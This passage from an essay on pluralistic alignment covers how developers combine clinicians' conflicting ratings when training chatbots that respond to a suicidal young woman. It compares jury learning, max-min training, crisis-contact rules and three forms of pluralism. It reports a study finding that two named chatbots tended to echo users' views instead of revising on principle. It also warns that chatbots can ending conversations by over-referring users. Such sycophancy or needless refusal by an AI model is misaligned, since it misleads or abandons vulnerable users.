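The paper concludes that disagreement carries useful information. That may be true, but averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every one. Training on only the unanimous cases could have done poorly because raters disagreed about 85% of the time, which left much less training data. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model reflects minority views better.

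If the developer knows which rater made each choice but not the rater's group, software can look for groups in the choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and gives it to the reward model. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of person and averaging the models' scores, which preserves the strength of each type's preferences. The result is still an average, however, and would favor R in the earlier example.

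### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the developer decides openly whose judgments should count. Software learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many matching juries, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

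Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 people. Their model predicted individual people's ratings with an average error of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone. When 18 online moderators chose their own juries of raters, 14% of the classifications changed.

HealthBench might have enough data to try predicting individual doctors' ratings, since its 186 physicians made an average of about 327 judgments each. But choosing a jury by country would also require knowing each physician's country and having several physicians from each. The software still has to combine the jurors' predicted ratings, so a developer would need to look at the individual predictions to see whether the jurors disagree.

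### Training for the least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups raters to protect minorities. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats both steps. While training the chatbot, it repeatedly checks which group is least satisfied and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favor.

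The first experiment tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to imitate two groups of people with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In one test of the chatbots, the minority group preferred the max-min chatbot to the original 56% of the time, compared with 45% for a chatbot trained with the single reward model. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 again simulated the raters. Simulated groups with clear, consistent tastes are also much easier to separate than real clinicians would be.

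Max-min training has a more basic problem when the scores come from choices. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, because only the differences between a camp's scores affect the predictions. Suppose the family camp's scores for P, R and Q are 2, 1.2 and 0, and the privacy camp's are 0, 1.2 and 2. The max-min choice is R. Now add 10 to all the family camp's scores. The model predicts the same choices as before, but the privacy camp's score is now the lower one for every response, so the max-min choice becomes that camp's favorite, Q.

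Shirali and colleagues reject max-min for this reason and prefer the average across types, although they call the choice a social and policy question. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by minimizing the largest regret, which is the gap between a group's score for the chosen option and its score for its favorite. In the example, R leaves both camps 0.8 points short, and adding 10 to all of one camp's scores doesn't change either gap.

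### Conditioning on a clinical framework

Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from expert disagreement, and one such method could use the frameworks they identified. Clinicians could declare before grading whether they put safety, engagement or cultural context first. This label would describe how a clinician judges, which a label for country or gender does not. The developer would add it to the reward model's input, and the model would score each response separately for each framework.

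A framework label would mean little with only one clinician per framework. A model trained on Jafari and colleagues' data would learn psychiatrist C's strictness about disclaimers as part of the "cultural context" framework, whether or not others with that outlook are equally strict.

A developer could test the label by leaving some clinicians out of the training data, then predicting their grades with a model given their declared framework and one that isn't. If the framework improves the predictions, it describes something that clinicians who declare it have in common. If it doesn't, the developer has only modeled the individuals in the panel. Even if it does, someone has to decide which framework's score the chatbot should follow.

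## Does averaging expert judgments erase legitimate pluralism?

Averaging clinicians' judgments can erase legitimate pluralism, which exists where competent people can reasonably hold incompatible positions. If clinicians disagree for good reasons, the average can hide their disagreement, and the developer may treat an open question as settled. But averaging loses nothing of value when they disagree because some of them were tired or misread the rubric.

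Jafari and colleagues make the case against averaging most directly. They describe the averages of their three psychiatrists' grades as "arithmetic midpoints" that reflect no individual expert's judgment. Kiana Jafari told Stanford HAI that developers who rely on such averages steer a model "toward no one's ideal at all". The argument has four premises:

1. Competent clinicians sometimes reach incompatible verdicts on the same response for sound reasons.
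2. The average of their verdicts matches no position that any of them holds.
3. A chatbot that developers train on the average acts on it.
4. Legitimate clinical positions should not disappear in this way.

If all four are true, developers shouldn't settle such disagreements by averaging. But each premise faces a serious objection.

### Is the disagreement just error?

A defender of averaging can argue that pooling grades cancels many independent mistakes, and that disagreement among three psychiatrists who graded each response once is weak evidence of anything deeper than error. That is a fair reply to Jafari's statement that it makes no difference whether a developer has 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. But the first premise requires only that some of the disagreement remain after repeat grading, clearer criteria and better information about the user.

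Another objection is that if two clinicians contradict each other, at least one must be in error. Nina Vasan, a co-author of the study, told Stanford HAI that the experts are each right in their own ways. But the argument works with a weaker claim, that two people can both be reasonable even if only one is right.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls explained why reasonable people can disagree. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People can agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently, and concepts such as "harm" have vague edges. Experience also affects judgment. One psychiatrist may have treated patients whose relatives beat them after a disclosure, and another may have treated patients who survived because their parents found them in time. They could reach opposite views about telling the family without either being careless.

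*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that uncertainty is the rational response to disagreement about norms. A developer who builds one side's norms into an AI system may give some people authority over others without being able to justify it. This worry applies to clinicians' priorities as much as to anyone else's. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes pluralism in medicine as several values that can't be reduced to one another and can lead to different but equally defensible decisions.

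### Can a compromise be fair?

The second premise is true of scores, since no clinician's position is "3.0", but it is often false of what a chatbot does. A chatbot trained on averaged scores may give the majority's preferred response almost every time, which leaves the majority's position intact and drops the minority's. It may instead learn a middle response, such as suggesting that the young woman who is hiding her suicidal thoughts from her family talk to someone she trusts.

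A middle response can be fair. Doctors often compromise, and a patient may do better with a plan that the whole team will carry out than with one doctor's favorite. But the doctors know what they are giving up and can refuse a plan they consider dangerous. Jafari and colleagues object that nobody explicitly chose the values implied by an averaged label. Some midpoints are also clinically worse than either original view, such as half an operation when one surgeon wants to operate today and another wants to leave the patient alone.

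A developer can test whether a middle response is a real compromise by showing it to clinicians from both camps. Those who favor involving the family might accept "someone you trust" if the chatbot asks about her parents later, and those who favor privacy might accept that condition. Or both camps might call the response evasive.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns about the second possibility, which it calls "alignment-induced consensus". Language models can produce polished text that seems to reconcile views that still conflict, or use safe abstractions to avoid deciding whose interests must yield. The phrase "someone you trust" may appeal to everyone partly because it leaves open whether her mother counts.

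### Doesn't the chatbot have to say something?

Any single message either encourages the young woman to tell her family or doesn't, so one camp won't get the response it favors whatever method the developer uses, including one that keeps every position in the data.

However, a developer can reject a position and still preserve it. When judges on an appeal court disagree, the majority decides the case, but the dissenting judges can publish their reasons and a later court may adopt them. Averaging ratings into one label leaves no record of the dissent. A developer could instead follow one clinical view, keep the other side's grades and reasons, say publicly which view it chose, and reconsider when new evidence arrives.

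The chatbot also doesn't have to give every user the same answer, or decide about the family in its first message. It can ask the young woman what her parents are like, and clinicians who were picturing different families may agree once they know her answer.

### Which positions deserve protection?

The fourth premise applies only to legitimate positions, and some professional customs are not legitimate. In a survey at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar American survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors were competent, sincere and nearly unanimous, but they kept patients from knowing something central to their own lives. Training a chatbot on their judgments would have taught it to deceive people.

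English courts have had to decide when a disputed medical practice is acceptable. In *Bolam* (1957), a psychiatric patient had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, at a time when doctors disagreed about using relaxants. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Later cases refined this test:

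- In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that 11 spinal specialists, out of more than 1,000 surgeons in the wider field, could be a responsible body.
- In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the experts' opinion must also have a logical basis.
- In *Montgomery* (2015), the Supreme Court held that patients' needs, rather than doctors' customs, determine which risks a doctor must disclose.

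These cases are about negligence, but their reasoning applies well to AI. A position can be legitimate even if few experts hold it, although it still has to withstand scrutiny. Experts also don't have the final say over choices that belong to the patient.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a reasonable answer more loosely, as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that "significant swaths of the population" agree with. Developers may add further restrictions, such as safety. The custom of hiding cancer diagnoses could have met this definition through its popularity, unless one of those restrictions ruled it out.

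A stricter standard would require that a position get the known facts right, that its supporters have reasons opponents can recognize as relevant to the patient's welfare, and that it respect the patient's basic rights. A clinician who wants to leave the parents out could meet this standard if the reason is that they might become violent, but not if the reason is that worried parents are tiresome to deal with.

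Human rights rule out some positions but leave many disputes open. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, which member states adopted by acclamation in 2005, says that cultural diversity deserves due regard but that nobody may invoke it to infringe human rights or the declaration's other principles, which include autonomy and privacy. This rules out the view that a grown woman's medical secrets belong to her father.

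The declaration doesn't say whether a chatbot should encourage her to tell him. Clinicians who favor privacy can cite the article on confidentiality, while those who favor involving the family can cite the article on minimizing harm. The declaration treats its principles as complementary and doesn't rank them.

Critics argue that the language of human rights is Western, and a vote by government delegates doesn't prove that communities everywhere accept it. *Human Dignity and Human Rights as a Common Ground* (Andorno, 2009) defends dignity and rights as a basis for global bioethics. Without a limit such as human rights, the most powerful people in a family or on a panel could decide which customs everyone else must follow.

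### What if she rejects her community's norms?

Suppose most people in the young woman's community believe that families should handle serious problems privately and that parents should decide what to do, but she disagrees. A chatbot that tried to respect her culture by urging her to tell her parents would side with them against her. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued similarly in a 1997 essay that protecting a group's customs can strengthen its powerful members' control over the others, often men's over women. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) also bars anyone from invoking diversity to limit human rights.

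Developers also can't reliably infer a user's values from their country. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, a rater's cultural zone explained only about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters. Even accurate national figures can mislead. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows this with a hypothetical example. In a version about families, 80% of older users and 20% of younger ones would want a chatbot to involve relatives, and the two groups are equally large. A model that predicts 20% for older users and 80% for younger ones gets the overall figure of 50% right, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

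Clinicians make this mistake in person too. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes an HIV-positive Mexican man in California who often failed to bring his HIV-positive son to the clinic. His clinicians blamed his cultural beliefs. In fact, he understood the disease very well. He missed visits because he was a poorly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time for so many appointments.

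Ignoring culture can do just as much damage. Kleinman and Benson also describe a student from Beijing who quit treatment in the United States. Her clinicians had used the terms "anxiety disorder" and "depressive disorder", and her family strongly stigmatized mental illness. She said that people in China would call her condition neurasthenia or stress. An anthropologist persuaded the clinicians to use her term, and they could then contact her again.

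In both cases, someone had to ask the patient, and Kleinman and Benson recommend that clinicians routinely ask what matters most to patients in their illness and treatment. They admit there is little robust evidence that systematic attention to culture improves care. But clinicians who don't ask are often guessing, and nobody checks their guesses. *Clinicians' assumptions about Sami culture and experience providing mental health services*, a study of care for Indigenous patients in Norway, found that most of the clinicians had not reflected on the differences between their general assumptions about Sami culture and what they saw in therapy.

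A developer could also make the opposite mistake and assume that any woman from a traditional community needs protection from her parents. The young woman's wish for secrecy might be part of her illness, since people with depression often believe they are a burden to their families. A clinician could reasonably question that belief with her without deciding for her that her parents should know.

### Who counts as an expert?

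People other than psychiatrists also know something about how a chatbot should respond to her. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers, peer supporters and community health workers may have their own frameworks, and that consulting only clinicians gives clinicians the power to define the correct response. They expect a broader panel to disagree more.

*Communication between Norwegian Pakistani patients and healthcare providers* summarizes Kleinman's division of health care into three overlapping sectors. The popular sector is individuals, families and communities; the professional sector is conventional medicine; and the folk sector is traditional and complementary practitioners. People move between these sectors during an illness, so a panel of doctors represents only part of the care that patients receive.

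Each group knows some things better than the others do, and each has blind spots:

| Group | What they may know best | Why others should check their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Signs of danger and the effects of treatment | They mostly see people who reach professional care |
| People who have been suicidal | What would have made them keep talking or leave | What they wanted may not suit other people, or keep them safe |
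| Relatives and carers | What happens at home after a disclosure | They may want to know even when the patient has good reason for secrecy |
| Peer supporters and community health workers | Which local services people trust | They may know the patient's family |
| Traditional and faith healers | Whom people turn to first, and how they describe distress | Some treatments are harmful, and healers may benefit from referrals |

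Giving these groups different questions makes more sense than giving everyone one vote on everything. Clinicians could judge whether the chatbot asked about suicidal plans properly, while people who have been suicidal could say whether they would have answered. The preferences of people who have been suicidal shouldn't automatically decide the matter, because the users at greatest risk may be the least interested in being handed over to a human. *Justice After Identity* treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, not as the final standard.

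OpenAI says clinicians, researchers, and organizations specializing in mental health and suicide prevention guided its work on a recent safety feature for people in crisis. It doesn't mention former patients or their relatives in the announcement. UNESCO's bioethics declaration calls for regular dialogue with the people concerned and for independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist ethics committees. This approach could be a better model for deciding what every chatbot must do.

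### A minimum standard with local variation

One alternative to averaging is to set the same minimum standard for every country and allow variation above it. In the young woman's case, the minimum might require the chatbot to ask about immediate danger, offer a service she can reach, refuse to give information about methods, and avoid sending her to anyone she has described as violent. Local services could then differ on how strongly to suggest telling her family.

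Current rules and products can differ greatly from place to place. China's rules for AI companions, which took effect on July 15, 2026, cover services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or services that answer factual questions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must collect details of a guardian or emergency contact. If they detect a life-threatening situation, such as suicidal intent, they must intervene and promptly notify that person.

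OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional system that lets adult users nominate one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then read the case and aim to decide within an hour whether to send a short alert. The alert mentions self-harm but includes no details from the chat.

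If the young woman had registered her parents as emergency contacts with a Chinese companion service and then revealed that she intended to kill herself, the provider would have to contact them. ChatGPT's feature would not alert her parents unless she had chosen one of them. A supporter of the Chinese rule could argue that someone nearby might reach her in time. A critic could argue that users will hide suicidal thoughts if they know who will get the call, and that the call could put a woman with a violent father in more danger. If she could name a friend instead, much of the conflict would disappear.

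UNESCO's declaration doesn't settle which policy is better, since it calls for confidentiality "to the greatest extent possible" and allows laws to limit its principles. But "we can keep this between us" could be false under either policy. The minimum standard should therefore also require chatbots to be honest about who might find out.

The main difficulty is deciding what belongs in the minimum. If one group writes it, its members may present their own preferences as universal requirements. A minimum limited to what nobody could dispute may protect very little. A reasonable test is whether clinicians from both camps would still support a requirement after hearing each other's reasons. Rights and evidence would also have to count, because both camps could share a bad custom.

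### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for an AI system to be pluralistic:

| Form | What the system does | What it might tell the young woman | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Some clinicians would encourage her to tell her family, and others would not | False balance, and too much to read in a crisis |
| Steerable | Faithfully follows a chosen perspective | Advice from a privacy-centered or family-centered clinician | Stereotyping, and someone has to choose the perspective |
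| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Family-centered advice in 70% of conversations, if 70% of clinicians favor it | Random differences between users, and harmful answers if they are common |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. It would suit someone who has recovered from depression and is calmly wondering whether to tell her parents about it. But a person who may be about to kill herself needs help more than an account of a professional dispute. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing false balance by stating how much support each answer has, but they note that language models struggle to do this.

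Covering all the reasonable views is also hard in practice. *VITAL* (2025), a test of pluralism in health, found that simple prompting covered more values than a system that combined several language models. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. The four that met their criteria for Overton pluralism all used a general population, and none tested coverage of views within a particular country or social group.

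Steerable pluralism works best when a service has a clear purpose. A crisis line could choose a framework that puts immediate safety first, and tell its users so. Choosing a framework for a user because she lives in India would bring back the problem of stereotyping. Clinicians' descriptions of their own frameworks may also be unreliable. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* cites evidence that physicians' clinical decisions diverge from the values they say they put first.

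Distributional pluralism would give women in the same position different advice by chance. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a similar compromise, a law that banned abortion for women born in even years and allowed it for women born in odd years. Each side would get its way in some cases, but he argued that most people would find the law absurd because it treats women differently for no reason that either side accepts.

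### Asking her without simply agreeing

A chatbot can avoid guessing the young woman's values by asking her, but it may then agree with whatever she says. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this danger affects all three forms of pluralism. A chatbot could reflect many views across millions of conversations while telling each user only what they already believe.

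Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three habits for chatbots in conversations about contested values. A chatbot should acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, point out when another reasonable view conflicts with the user's, and change its position only for a good reason, not because the user insists. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now outdated, tended to follow the user's view and did poorly at revising their answers on principle. The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about which revisions are principled.

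If the young woman says that her father hit her the last time she asked for help, the chatbot has a good reason to stop suggesting that she tell him. If she only says "stop asking about my family", it can drop the subject for now, but it shouldn't tell her that her parents could never help. Because questions take time and she may not answer them, the chatbot should refer her to the crisis service before asking about her family.

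### What Jafari and colleagues recommend

Jafari and colleagues want developers to publish the reliability of their experts' ratings and disclose which clinical perspectives shaped a system. Both steps take little effort compared with collecting the ratings, but disclosure doesn't give users any choice. Their other four recommendations would change how developers use the ratings.

Developers should average ratings only for qualities on which experts agree well enough. But in Jafari and colleagues' study, every quality fell below their threshold for adequate single-rater reliability. With those results, a developer following this rule could not average any ratings unless they judged agreement by the reliability of the whole panel, which is higher.

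They also recommend keeping the ratings from each declared clinical framework separate, which helps only if clinicians' declarations predict their grades.

A service with a known purpose, such as a crisis hotline, could then give more weight to the clinicians whose framework fits that purpose. Jafari and colleagues admit that this doesn't work for a general chatbot, whose next user could be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. They leave open how a chatbot could detect the difference and switch frameworks during a conversation.

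Finally, they recommend more cautious behavior or human review where experts disagree most. Caution is hard to define when each camp considers the other's response dangerous, and it can harm some users more than others. Jafari and colleagues warn that people with little access to professional care may lose a source of support if a chatbot keeps ending conversations and referring them elsewhere, while people in an acute crisis may suffer if it refers them too late.

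Human review has its own risks. A draft of the Chinese rules required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules dropped the requirement. In OpenAI's system, reviewers decide whether to send an alert but don't join the chat.

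Large-scale review would also need many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, reviewers for a service with 100 million weekly users would have to consider 150,000 people each week. Spending ten minutes on each person would take about 625 full-time staff.

### What could the chatbot tell her?

The chatbot could combine these approaches in the young woman's case. It could start with the minimum standard by asking whether she has a plan and is in danger now, pointing her to a crisis service she can reach, and telling her honestly whether anyone might be notified. If she is in immediate danger, getting her urgent help comes first. Otherwise, the chatbot could ask, "What do you think would happen if your parents found out?"

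If she says her father would hurt her, the chatbot should help her find someone outside the home who wouldn't tell him. If she fears shame or gossip, it could ask whether she trusts one relative, or suggest a counselor and explain what that counselor would keep confidential. If she says her parents are kind but have enough to worry about, it could gently question whether she would be a burden and offer to help her work out what to say. If she doesn't want to answer, it shouldn't assume a reason based on her country or religion.

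Clinicians from both camps could probably accept most of this. They would still disagree about how many times to mention kind parents after she has said no. A developer has to choose a number, and could publish it with the reasons some clinicians wanted a different one.
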